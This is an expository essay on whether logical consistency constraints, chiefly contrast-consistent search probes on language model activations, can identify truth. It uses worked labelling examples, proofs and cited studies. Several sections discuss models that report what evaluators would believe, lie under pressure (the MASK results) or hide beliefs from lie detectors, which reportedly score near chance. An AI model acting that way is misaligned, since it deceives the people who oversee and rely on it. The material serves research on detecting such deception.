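# Why consistency constraints do not identify truth, and what could

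## What it means for consistency to identify truth

Consistency-based methods try to separate true statements from false ones without using verified answers. They search for a way to label a set of statements true or false that follows the rules truth follows, such as giving a statement and its negation opposite labels. They then treat the resulting labels as the truth, or as what an AI system represents as true. Researchers turned to these methods because the usual approach, comparing answers with verified ones, fails when the system can correctly answer questions that the people examining it cannot.

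*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns to predict whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every label is right, the system may learn either to report whether the code is correct or to report what the engineer would conclude. These policies differ only on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer, which is where the engineer most needs help. The paper proves that a training strategy may produce the second policy even when all the feedback was correct, if the strategy has no preference among equally capable systems and the evaluator would err somewhere outside the training conditions.

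One response is to check whether the answers fit together instead of whether each one is right, much as a lawyer who was not at the scene does in cross-examination. A contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong, and finding it requires no independent knowledge of the facts. But answers that do not contradict each other may still be false.

### Two labellings that pass every check

A small example has two basic statements, or *atoms*: A, "the bridge is closed", and B, "the ferry is running". It also has four statements built from them: "not A", "not B", "A and B", and "if A then B". A *labelling* assigns 1 (true) or 0 (false) to every statement in the set. A *consistency constraint* restricts how labels relate to each other without specifying which labels are correct. This example has four constraints. A and "not A" get opposite labels, and so do B and "not B". "A and B" gets a 1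 when both A and B do, and a 0 otherwise. "If A then B" gets a 0 when A has a 1 and B has a 0, and a 1 otherwise.

| Statement | First labelling | Second labelling | Third labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge is closed (A) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The bridge is not closed | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The ferry is running (B) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The ferry is not running | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The bridge is closed and the ferry is running | 1 | 0 | 1 |
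| If the bridge is closed, the ferry is running | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *Constraints violated* | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The bottom row is the *objective*, the score or loss that a method optimises when it searches for a labelling. Lower is better. The third labelling breaks the rules for "and" and "if", so the search discards it. The other two have perfect scores, but one would lead a traveller to the ferry and the other to the bridge.

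Suppose the first labelling is the true one. The second is then a *rival labelling*, meaning one that differs from the truth but satisfies the same constraints. The change that turns the first into the second is an *invariance*, because it alters the labels and leaves the objective unchanged. Truth is *identified* when no other admissible labelling does as well on the objective, where "admissible" means that the method could in principle return it. In this example truth is not identified. The constraints do rule out sixty of the sixty-four possible labellings of the six statements. The remaining four correspond to the four possible states of the bridge and the ferry, and the constraints give no information about which state is actual.

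People also produce labellings that are consistent but mistaken. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, showed five annotators pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was more likely to be the man's. The consistency constraint was that an annotator who picks the first post over the second must not also pick the second over the first. The annotators never broke it, but they were right only 60% of the time on the test pairs and 53.8% on the training pairs. Guessing would give 50% on both.

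### Exact ties and practical failures

A claim that consistency "fails to find the truth" can mean two things. In the hard version, two labellings tie exactly on the objective, so neither a better search nor more unlabelled statements of the same kind can separate them. If we add a third atom to the example, "the café is open", along with its negation and its combinations with A and B, both perfect labellings extend to the new statements without violating a constraint. The tie remains however many such statements we add. Only a different kind of information, such as a look at the bridge, can break it.

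The practical version concerns which labelling a method tends to return, which can depend on the starting point of the search, the system under study or the wording of the questions. The two claims are logically independent. A method might return the truth nine times in ten despite an exact tie, but something other than the constraints would then be favouring the truth, and one would want to know what it was before trusting the method on new questions.

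A colour-matching problem isolates the hard version. In *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, Xu and Kanan (2026) consider two systems, say two people, who each judge how different certain colours look from one another. An algorithm receives the two tables of differences without the colour names and must work out which colour in one table corresponds to which in the other. Its objective sums the squared mismatches between the tables over all pairs of colours. Suppose the colours are nine hues of equal saturation and brightness, equally spaced around a colour circle. Rotating the circle by one step leaves every distance unchanged, so a matching that pairs each hue with the next one around the circle scores exactly as well as the correct matching. Xu and Kanan prove, simply by renaming the indices in the sum, that the same is true of any relabelling that preserves all the distances, whatever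 the sample size or the optimiser.

They then raised the number of restarts of the search from 5 to 320. On a simulated ring of nine hues, the average error barely changed, from 0.638 to 0.623, while nine irregularly placed points allowed correct recovery at every number of restarts. On a published set of 93 colours, the error fell from 0.155 to 0.052, so the difficulty there was optimisation, and more computation helped. Sampling up to 72 hues around the ring left the tie in place, but varying the saturation and brightness of only nine colours broke it.

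The theorem depends on the geometry, however. When Xu and Kanan used real people's judgements of nine such hues, exact recovery rose from 62% to 100% with more search, because human colour perception is asymmetrical enough that a rotation changes the distances. Proofs about true and false labels likewise hold only for a stated objective and set of admissible labellings, and a real system may not be as symmetrical as the proof requires.

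### Looking for truth inside a language model

Most consistency-based searches of the past few years work on *language models*, programs that take a stretch of text and assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of "New Orleans is in", after which a good model assigns "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of computations called layers. Each layer revises the lists and moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The numbers at a layer are the model's *activations* there. Researchers with access to the model can read all of them, which is far more than anyone can read from a human brain.

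Researchers cannot tell what activations encode just by reading the numbers, so they use a *probe*, a small separate classifier that takes activations as input and outputs a label. Probes are usually linear, meaning that they multiply each number by a weight and turn the sum into a score. The probe does not receive the text itself. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the procedure to inferring from a brain scan alone whether a person who is considering a claim believes it.

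Researchers can train a probe on labelled examples, but when they have no labels they can use *contrast pairs* instead. A contrast pair is the same question written twice, once with each answer, such as "Is the bridge closed? Yes" and "Is the bridge closed? No". Researchers can know that one half is true and the other false without knowing whether the bridge is closed. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe to give confident, opposite scores to the two halves of each pair.

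*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced CCS and the hope behind this line of work. A model that learns to imitate human writing may repeat human misconceptions, and a model that learns to please human raters may produce errors the raters cannot detect. But truth is useful for many tasks, so such a model might represent it internally even when its output is false. To find that representation, Burns and colleagues proposed using truth's logical structure, which they thought "few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy". A feature here is any property of the text that the activations encode, such as its grammar or sentiment.

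The first results gave people reason to take the idea seriously. Across ten sets of questions, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for a calibrated reading of the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with the correct answers. The averages exclude one of the six models tested, which had seen most of the datasets in training. Burns and colleagues also put absurdly wrong answers before the questions. The accuracy of one model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on that model held steady. This second result is weaker than it looks, because most of the models were barely affected by the misleading text. A prefix of correct answers also lowered accuracy similarly, so the drop may have come mainly from the strangeness of the prompt rather than its falsehood.

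The hope depends on there being few consistent features. A model that has read a great deal of text about a harbour town might encode whether the bridge is closed, but also what the ferry company would announce or what a badly informed tourist would assume. Each of these is a way to label statements true or false, and each may be free of contradictions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, discuss a fallback position on which such features exist but are few enough to list, so that one could pick out the model's own knowledge. They disagree with it because representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet. Neither paper counts such features, so both sides rely on expectations here. But the argument from prediction seems stronger, because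 it gives a reason for a model to acquire many consistent points of view, while the original hope comes with no comparable reason for it to acquire only a handful.

### What is true, what the model believes and what it says

So far "the truth" has referred to several targets that discussions of these methods often treat as one. Suppose the bridge is closed and the ferry is running. A model's training text predates the closure, and the model represents the bridge as open and the ferry as idle. The model then replies to a user who seems determined to hear bad news that the bridge is closed and the ferry is not running. The facts, the model's belief and its assertion are three different labellings, each internally consistent.

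Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it matches the speaker's own best guess about them. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separately measures accuracy, which compares a model's belief with the facts, and honesty, which compares its statement with its belief. The researchers put each model in a situation that gave it a motive to lie about a proposition, then asked it about the same proposition in neutral terms. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. A test that only compared statements with facts would not have separated these opposite trends.

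The weak point in any such measurement is how it identifies the model's belief. Ren and colleagues count an answer as a model's belief if the model gives it when nothing pressures it to lie, and gives the same answer to repeated and related questions. This test of belief again relies on consistency, so a model that told the same falsehood in every neutral setting would count as sincerely mistaken.

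Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found this problem in the models researchers use to test lie detectors. A model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or it may repeat the claim without any belief about it. Cooney and colleagues saw little evidence of the contrary belief in seven families of models that researchers had trained to behave deceptively. They therefore trained thirteen models whose written reasoning states the hidden belief while the final answer denies it. On these models, two earlier kinds of detector scored 0.52 and 0.50, where 0.5 is chance, and a new kind of probe scored 0.65. A judge that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the selection of the models had favoured beliefs that show up in writing. They conclude that current detectors cannot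 support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

A probe that predicts the facts well does not settle the matter either. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish believing something from merely carrying information about it. Tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife, but the snow has no beliefs about it. On their account, a belief is a state that is defective if it is false, while coherence is a demand on a whole set of beliefs. Someone who believes both that Paris is in France and that it is not must change something, but the demand need not dictate what. Herrmann and Levinstein likewise treat coherence as only one of four requirements for a belief-like representation, along with accuracy, uniformity across subjects and actual use by the model.

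These distinctions affect what a tester can conclude from a good score. Burns and colleagues tested CCS on questions whose answers people already know, such as whether a film review is favourable. On such questions, the facts, the model's belief and the answer an ordinary person would give are mostly the same, so a probe that tracked any one of them would score about equally well. To find out which one a probe tracks, a tester needs cases where they differ, like the bridge that closed after the model's training text was written, and needs independent grounds for knowing the right answer in each.

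## Negation: why every yes/no labelling can score perfectly

CCS imposes a single consistency constraint: the two halves of a contrast pair must get opposite labels. This makes CCS the easiest method to count rival labellings for, and there are as many of them as possible.

### How CCS gets from questions to answers

Burns and colleagues turn each of n yes/no questions into a contrast pair, with a yes half and a no half. They record the model's activations at the last token of each half, which gives two lists of numbers per question.

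The halves differ in whether they are true, but they also differ in their last word. A probe that tracked only that word would satisfy the constraint perfectly, and would answer yes to every question. To prevent this, CCS averages the activations of all the yes halves and subtracts that average from each of them, then does the same for the no halves. After this *centring*, both groups have an average of zero in every direction. (Burns and colleagues also rescale the activations, but they consider that step less essential.)

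The probe adds a constant to its weighted sum of these numbers, and a *sigmoid*, an S-shaped function, converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Very negative totals give scores near 0 and very positive ones give scores near 1. Write p⁺ for the score of the yes half and p⁻ for the score of the no half. Burns and colleagues want each score to be the probability that the half is true, so they adjust the weights to make two terms small:

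- consistency: (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)²
- confidence: (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

The CCS loss is the sum of the consistency and confidence terms, averaged over all pairs. Both terms are needed, because a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything has a perfect consistency term and one that outputs 0 for everything has a perfect confidence term. Together they push one score in each pair towards 1 and the other towards 0. Burns and colleagues ran the search ten times from random starting weights and kept the run with the lowest loss.

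The two halves give two estimates of the probability that the answer is yes, p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, and CCS averages them:

averaged prediction = (p⁺ + 1 − p⁻) / 2

A value above 0.5 means one answer and a value below 0.5 means the other, but the loss doesn't determine which is which. Burns and colleagues computed the accuracy both ways on the labelled test set and reported the higher figure. (They also sketched a way to decide without labels, using statements joined by "and".) Reporting the higher figure raises a probe's accuracy slightly. With 400 test questions, as in most of their datasets, pure guessing would average about 52%, so the correction to a result of 71.2% is small. More importantly, the method needed labelled answers to choose between a labelling and its global flip, the version with every answer reversed.

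### Any feature of the questions reaches zero loss

The global flip is only one of the ties. Farquhar and colleagues proved that any way at all of sorting the questions into two groups attains the best possible loss. Let h be a rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question. It might assign 1 when the true answer is yes, when the ferry company would say yes, or when the question has an odd number of letters. Now consider a probe with

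p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h.

The scores add up to 1, so the consistency term is zero. One of them is 0, so the confidence term is zero too. Because both terms are squares, no probe can do better. The averaged prediction is (h + 1 − (1 − h)) / 2 = h, which exactly reproduces the rule's labels.

There are 2ⁿ ways to assign 1 or 0 to n questions, and all of them have the same loss. Burns and colleagues trained on 600 questions from most of their datasets, which gives about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ labellings. Any labelling can be turned into any other by swapping the scores of the two halves of each pair on which they disagree. Each swap reverses one answer without changing the loss. The pairs can be swapped one at a time because each has its own term in the loss and no term connects two pairs, so a wrong answer about the bridge does not conflict with a right answer about the ferry. Choosing the better side at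 the end only decides between each labelling and its complete reversal, which leaves 2ⁿ⁻¹ possibilities.

### Turning one probe into any other

A sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so a real probe can only approach the perfect scores in this proof. The second theorem of Farquhar and colleagues shows that truth has no advantage among imperfect scores either. For any probe and any target labelling g, there is another probe with exactly the same loss whose answers are g.

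The construction uses *exclusive or*, or XOR, which is true when exactly one of two things is true. Farquhar and colleagues extend it to fractions:

a ⊕ b = (1 − a)b + (1 − b)a

If b is 0, the result is a. If b is 1, the result is 1 − a. So b works as a switch that either leaves a score alone or replaces it with its complement. Let f be the answers of the original probe. Then f ⊕ g is 1 on exactly those questions where the original answers differ from the target, and the new probe is

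p′ = p ⊕ (f ⊕ g).

In words, where the old probe already gives the target answer, keep both scores. Everywhere else, subtract both from 1.

To prove the theorem, we only need to check a pair whose scores change. The quantity inside the consistency term goes from p⁺ + p⁻ − 1 to (1 − p⁺) + (1 − p⁻) − 1. This only flips its sign, so its square is unchanged. The averaged prediction goes from v to 1 − v, which reverses the answer unless v is exactly 0.5, an exception the published proof omits. The original loss causes trouble in the confidence term.

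Suppose a probe gives a pair the scores 0.9 and 0.2. The table compares this with two ways of reversing the answer.

| | Scores (yes half, no half) | Consistency | Confidence | Original loss | Symmetrised loss | Averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.85 (yes) |
| Scores exchanged | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.15 (no) |
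| Each score subtracted from 1 | 0.1, 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.15 (no) |

Exchanging the scores preserves the original loss, but taking complements lowers it from 0.05 to 0.02. The reason is that the original confidence term only rewards scores near 0. A score of 0.9 is just as decisive as a score of 0.1, but it earns nothing. Farquhar and colleagues therefore use a symmetrised term:

confidence = (the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻)²

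Taking complements only reorders these four numbers, so the smallest stays the same and the theorem holds. The paper also justifies the change independently of the proof. If a probe has to give every statement the same score, the original loss is lowest at 0.4, and there is no reason to want that downward bias. The symmetrised loss is equally low at 0.4 and 0.6.

The ties exist even without the correction. Both terms of the original loss treat p⁺ and p⁻ alike, so swapping the two scores would prove the same result. The original loss does distinguish a linear probe from its global flip, because reversing the sign of every weight and of the constant turns each score into its complement. The loss is lower for whichever version gives lower scores overall, which is unrelated to which version is true.

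### Other losses for contrast pairs

Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, introduced another loss for the same task, with an adjustable setting. At one value it produced nearly the same probe weights as CCS, and at another it reached a higher test accuracy. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed each term of the symmetrised CCS loss in turn. On five datasets where CCS works well, the confidence term alone, which was meant to prevent a trivial solution, gave average accuracies between 81% and 100%. The consistency term alone, which expresses the negation constraint, gave between 60% and 70%, so it contributed less to the method's success.

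They explain this by the amount of variation in the activations. In a direction where activations barely vary, every total is close to zero and every score is close to 0.5, so the two scores add up to about 1 regardless of the statements' content. The confidence term steers the probe away from such directions and towards ones with a lot of variation. Schouten and Bloem argue that the two halves should cancel out relative to how much the activations vary, so they replace the loss. For each pair, their method multiplies the probe's total for the yes half by its total for the no half, before any sigmoid. It then picks the direction that makes the sum of these products most negative. A product is negative when the two totals fall on opposite sides of zero.

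The new objective has a definite solution that does not depend on random starting weights, which is an improvement. But exchanging two numbers does not change their product, so reversing any single pair still leaves the objective unchanged.

The method also ranks directions, which can show when a dataset contains more than one good candidate. On COPA, a set of questions about plausible causes and effects, two directions stood out. The top one tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy, compared with 68% for the best CCS run. Someone without labels who chose the top-ranked direction would therefore have picked sentiment instead of correctness.

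### Which labellings a linear probe can express

Both theorems show that certain probes exist as mathematical functions. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, this doesn't mean that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. A linear probe has only one weight per activation, and centring restricts it further, so it may be unable to express most of the 2ⁿ labellings.

With few questions, the probe can produce almost any yes/no labelling, but it cannot answer yes to every question or no to every question. Let z⁺ and z⁻ be the probe's totals for the yes and no halves of a question before the sigmoid, b the constant it adds, and n the number of questions. The centred activations of the yes halves sum to zero, so the z⁺ values sum to n × b. The z⁻ values sum to n × b for the same reason. The probe answers yes when z⁺ is greater than z⁻, so if it answered yes to every question,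 the z⁺ values would have a larger sum than the z⁻ values. This is impossible because the two sums are equal, and the same reasoning rules out answering no to every question.

To see that nothing else is excluded, suppose the activations have at least 2n − 2 dimensions and are in general position, which here means that the 2n centred lists satisfy no linear relation except the two that centring creates. Suitable weights can then give the yes halves any totals that sum to zero, and independently give the no halves any totals that sum to zero (with b = 0). Pick any labelling with k yes answers, where k is neither 0 nor n, and a large number M. Then set

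- z⁺ = M/k for the questions labelled yes
- z⁺ = −M/(n − k) for the questions labelled no
- z⁻ = −z⁺ for every question.

Both sets of totals sum to zero, as required. Opposite totals give scores that add up to 1, so the consistency term is zero. As M grows, the scores approach 0 and 1, so the confidence term shrinks towards zero. A linear probe can therefore bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero for 2ⁿ − 2 of the 2ⁿ labellings, or six of the eight when there are three questions.

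The condition on dimensions is easy to meet. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 activations per token at each layer, enough for up to 2,561 pairs, and Schouten and Bloem note that probe datasets often have fewer samples than the model has dimensions. But Burns and colleagues usually pooled about nine wordings of each question, which makes around 5,400 pairs, so the derivation doesn't cover their main results directly. Beyond the limit set by the dimensions, each added pair lowers the share of the 2ⁿ labellings that a linear probe can express, although the number it can express keeps rising. By a standard result on linear classifiers, a probe with d dimensions can still produce half of all labellings when there are 2d pairs in general position, though not all of that half at a low loss.

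A stronger objection is that most of these rivals fit only the training questions. A probe that fits an arbitrary labelling of 600 questions has in effect memorised them, and its scores would probably stop being consistent on new questions. A researcher could detect this without any labels by computing the loss on held-out pairs. CCS also does better than memorisation would allow. When Burns and colleagues trained it on Amazon product reviews and tested it on their other datasets, it averaged 71.8% accuracy. The rivals that matter in practice therefore follow some feature that the model also encodes for new questions, such as what the ferry company would announce.

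### When most of the answers are the same

Centring can remove some of the difference between true and false, even when it leaves the true labelling expressible. For any direction, a pair's gap is the total for its yes half minus the total for its no half. Centring subtracts the average gap from every pair's gap. This is meant to remove the effect of the words "Yes" and "No", which is roughly the same in every pair. But if most of the yes halves are true, the average gap also contains some of the difference between true and false.

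Suppose nine of ten questions have the answer yes. Along the direction that encodes truth, the gap averages 2 for those nine and is −2 for the tenth, ignoring the effect of the final word. The average gap is then (9 × 2 − 2) / 10 = 1.6. Subtracting this average moves a yes question with a gap of 1.5 to −0.1, so the probe labels it no, even though its direction is exactly right. With five answers of each kind, the average gap would be zero and the same question would keep its gap of 1.5.

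*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes this argument with diagrams and then tests it. In one toy case, a third of the answers are yes, and centring reverses one pair in three. If every answer is yes, the authors expect accuracy to fall to 50%. To test the effect, they removed questions from two of the original datasets to create unequal splits. Accuracy fell considerably on film reviews only once the split reached about 20/80, and on RTE, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, only at about 10/90.

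Burns and colleagues balanced the answers in all their datasets, which required knowing those answers. The calibrated baseline they compared CCS with also assumed an even split, so the comparison was fair in this respect, but neither method was entirely free of information about the labels. The assumption of an even split matters most for the questions safety researchers would like to ask. The post's example is whether a proposed plan would be catastrophic for humanity, where one hopes nearly all the answers are no.

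### Exclusive-or features

A model can encode a feature of a question without a linear probe being able to use that feature as a rival to truth. Suppose half the questions mention the bridge and the model has a direction for that. Both halves of a pair mention the bridge equally, so a probe along this direction gives them the same score, and the consistency term is large. The zero-loss probe in the first theorem instead outputs h on the yes half and the opposite of h on the no half. This output is h ⊕ s, where s is 0 for the yes half and 1 for the no half.

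A linear probe cannot compute this XOR from separate directions for h and s. Its total would have the form αh + βs + c, where α, β and c are constants. The total would have to be positive when exactly one of h and s is 1, and adding those two cases gives α + β + 2c > 0. It would have to be negative when h and s are equal, and adding those two cases gives α + β + 2c < 0, which contradicts the first inequality. The probe can therefore follow h only if the activations also contain a direction for h ⊕ s.

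Truth needs such a direction because a half is true when the answer is yes and the half says "Yes", or when the answer is no and the half says "No", which is the XOR of the correct answer and s. But some of the probes that Farquhar and colleagues trained tracked an irrelevant word added to the end of each text, which unfortunately suggests that XORs with unimportant features can be readable too.

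Rohin Shah, a co-author of the paper, had suggested that models that linearly encode two features may often encode their XOR as well, even without an obvious use for it. Sam Marks, who studies how language models represent truth, doubted this and set out to disprove it in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024). Marks took true and false statements about the locations of cities, along with their negations, put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each, and trained probes with labels on the activations of LLaMA-2-13B. A probe could detect whether exactly one of two conditions held: the speaker was Alice, or the statement contained "not". It is hard to see how a model would use that information. Marks then centred the negated and unnegated statements separately, much as CCS centres the yes and no halves. After this, a probe could no longer detect "not", but it could still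 detect the XOR. Probes reached perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on every XOR Marks tested, and Marks conceded that Shah was right.

Later evidence is more mixed. One commenter who tried a similar experiment on a different model got over 90% accuracy on each of two features but at most 75% on their XOR. A probe can reach 75% just by detecting whether at least one feature is present, since that matches the XOR in three of the four cases, so this result does not support the claim. Another commenter showed that a model needs on the order of 2^(N/2) dimensions to make the XOR of every subset of N features linearly readable, which limits a model with 5,120 dimensions to about 24 features. But rivals to truth in CCS only need XORs of two features, h and s, and there are far fewer pairs than subsets.

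Marks reran the experiment after shuffling the model's weights and concluded that chance alone does not explain why a model encodes useless XORs. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, offers a mechanism in a much smaller network, which learned to detect whether both inputs were on for every pair among 100 inputs. Every neuron contributed to every output, and the neurons' responses made any logical function of two inputs linearly readable, including XOR. So a network trained only on "and" gets XOR as a by-product. Reading an XOR takes larger weights than reading a single input, roughly twice as large by Newgas's simplified figures for the circuit.

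This helps explain why ordinary probes, trained with labels, often work on new data. If a simple feature and an XOR both fit the labels, training tends to settle on the simple feature, which needs smaller weights. Marks likewise found that the simple features accounted for much more of the variation in the activations than their XORs did. This preference can't keep CCS from choosing an XOR, because centring removes s, a feature of the question alone fails the consistency term, and everything that remains, including truth, is an XOR with s.

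One could try to remove the unwanted XORs by centring more finely. In *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) sort the activations into clusters and then normalise within each cluster. If the clusters separate the questions that mention the bridge from the rest, then h is constant within each cluster, and centring the yes and no halves there removes h ⊕ s along with s. Schouten and Bloem report that this procedure improved the accuracy of CCS in various settings. But the answers now need to be roughly balanced within every cluster, because centring would also remove the truth from a cluster where every answer is yes.

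There is some reason to expect truth to stand out among the XORs. Schouten and Bloem examined statements about cities in Llama-2-7b, a smaller model from the same family, and found three perpendicular directions. One encoded whether a statement was negated, one whether it would be true without the negation, and one whether it was true as written. Truth as written is the XOR of the other two, yet it was the most contrast-consistent direction. An XOR that helps to predict text can evidently be much more prominent than one that only pairs a speaker's name with the word "not". But what the ferry company would announce also helps to predict text, so it could stand out too.

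## Conjunction, implication and probability: which labellings remain

The CCS loss compares each statement only with its own negation, but truth also obeys rules that connect different statements, such as the rule for "and". These rules should remove many of the rival labellings that satisfy the negation constraint. With two atomic statements, we can count how many.

### Counting the survivors

A *world* assigns true or false to every atom. The two atoms here, "the bridge is closed" and "the ferry is running", give four worlds. Two statements express the same *proposition* if they hold in exactly the same worlds, as "the ferry is running" and "it is false that the ferry is not running" do. We will assume that such statements get the same label. Each proposition then corresponds to a set of worlds, so with four worlds there are 2⁴ = 16 propositions.

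| Worlds where it holds | Propositions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | The bridge is closed and not closed (a contradiction) |
| One | 4 | The bridge is closed and the ferry is running |
| Two | 6 | The bridge is closed; the ferry is not running |
| Three | 4 | If the bridge is closed, the ferry is running |
| All four | 1 | The bridge is closed or not closed (a tautology) |

Each of the sixteen can get a 1 or a 0, so without constraints there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 labellings.

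The negation constraint leaves 256 labellings. The sixteen propositions form eight pairs, each a proposition and its negation. Labelling one proposition in a pair fixes the label of the other, so there are eight free choices and 2⁸ = 256 labellings.

**Negation and pairwise implication leave 12 labellings.** One proposition implies another if the second holds in every world where the first does. If a proposition is labelled 1, everything it implies must also be labelled 1. A contradiction implies every proposition, including its own negation, the tautology. These two need opposite labels, so the contradiction must be labelled 0.

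Now take the four propositions that each hold in a single world. Any two of them exclude each other, so each implies the other's negation, and at most one of the four can get a 1. That leaves two cases:

- One of them gets a 1. Call its world w. It implies every proposition that holds in w, so all of those get a 1 and their negations get a 0. This settles all sixteen labels, and the result reports exactly what is true in w. There are four choices of w, so this case gives 4 labellings.
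- None of them gets a 1. Their negations, which hold in three worlds each, then all get a 1. Only the six propositions that hold in two worlds are still open. They form three pairs: the bridge is closed or not, the ferry is running or not, and the two atoms have the same truth value or different ones. None of the six implies another, so all three choices are free and this case gives 2³ = 8 labellings.

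**Negation and conjunction leave 4.** Under the conjunction rule, "p and q" gets a 1 exactly when p and q both do. We can build all sixteen propositions from the two atoms with "not" and "and", because "p or q" is the negation of "not p and not q", so the labels of the atoms fix all the others. There are four ways to label two atoms, and each produces the labelling that is true in one world. Implication needs no separate check, because if p implies q, then "p and q" is the same proposition as p, and a 1 for p forces a 1 for q.

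The same counts for three atoms, which give eight worlds and 256 propositions, show how quickly the constraints diverge.

| Constraints | Two atoms | Three atoms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65,536 | about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ |
| Negation | 256 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| Negation and pairwise implication | 12 | 229,809,982,112 |
| Negation and conjunction | 4 | 8 |

The twelve-digit number comes from *Number of self-dual monotone Boolean functions of n variables*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). A labelling is self-dual if it respects negation and monotone if it respects implication, and the variables correspond to worlds.

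### How conjunction detects the global flip

Negation cannot detect the global flip, so the 256 labellings that respect it consist of 128 labellings and their 128 reversals.

Conjunction does detect it. Write a and b for the labels of two statements. Their conjunction should get the smaller of the two, min(a, b). After a flip the statements have the labels 1 − a and 1 − b, and the conjunction has

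1 − min(a, b) = max(1 − a, 1 − b).

The flipped labelling treats every "and" as an "or", because it gives a conjunction the larger of its parts' two labels. This breaks the rule for "and" wherever the two rules differ. Suppose the bridge is closed and the ferry is not running. The true labels for A, B and "A and B" are 1, 0 and 0. The flip turns them into 0, 1 and 1, so the conjunction is labelled true although one of its parts is labelled false. If both atoms were true, the flip would turn 1, 1, 1 into 0, 0, 0, which still obeys the rule for "and", so this conjunction could not expose the flip. A test needs a conjunction whose parts have different labels, and joining any statement to its negation always provides one. Conjunctions could therefore settle which way round to read a CCS probe without verified answers, as Burns and colleagues suggested.

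A single tautology also removes the flip. We know without checking that the bridge is either closed or not closed, so we can require a 1 for that statement. Exactly one labelling from each of the 128 pairs then remains. If negation is the only other constraint, 127 of those 128 labellings are still false.

### Eight labellings that match no world

Eight of the twelve labellings that respect negation and implication do not describe any possible state of the harbour, but they are not arbitrary. Suppose someone gives a probability of 2/5 to the world where the bridge is closed and the ferry is running, and 1/5 to each of the other three. This person labels a statement 1 if it is more likely than not, and 0 otherwise. "The bridge is closed" and "the ferry is running" each have a probability of 3/5 and get a 1, but their conjunction has a probability of 2/5 and gets a 0.

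This policy satisfies the negation constraint because exactly one of a statement and its negation is more likely than not, unless both have probability 1/2. It satisfies the implication constraint because a conclusion is at least as probable as any single premise that implies it. It can violate the conjunction constraint because two claims can each be likely but unlikely to both be true.

All eight labellings have this form. Four come from giving one world probability 2/5 and the others 1/5 each, and the other four come from giving three worlds 1/3 each and the fourth 0. A formula in *Number of self-dual monotonic Boolean functions on n variables* (Knuth, 2005) gives the same breakdown, splitting the twelve labellings into four that depend on one world, four that depend on three, and four that depend on all of them.

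A vote can produce the same pattern. Suppose one resident believes the bridge is closed and the ferry is running, another believes the bridge is closed and the ferry is idle, and a third believes the bridge is open and the ferry is running. Each resident's beliefs are consistent. Two of the three believe the bridge is closed, and two believe the ferry is running, but only one believes both. Majority belief therefore respects negation and implication but not conjunction.

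This reading of the surviving labellings does not extend to larger cases. There are 23 kinds of labelling that depend on six worlds and respect negation and implication. Knuth (2005), in *Number of nonisomorphic self-dual monotone Boolean functions of n variables*, notes that only 14 of them are weighted majorities. The other nine do not match "more likely than not" under any assignment of probabilities.

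The eight labellings also show that a model with sensible, uncertain opinions would break the conjunction rule if we rounded each of its probabilities to a yes or a no. So a violation need not mean that a probe has missed the model's opinions or that those opinions are confused, and a strict search for consistent labels could pass over the feature we are looking for.

### Why full logic leaves every world

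Adding more logical rules, such as rules for "or", for "exactly one of these", or for arguments with a hundred premises, would not reduce the four labellings to three. A law of logic holds in every world, so the labelling that is true in a given world satisfies all of these rules. With n independent atoms, 2ⁿ labellings remain.

Facts can rule out some of these worlds. If we accept from a timetable that the ferry runs only while the bridge is closed, three of the four worlds remain, and checking the bridge would rule out at least one more. Full logical consistency therefore leaves one labelling for each world compatible with the established facts, and it gives no reason to prefer one labelling over another.

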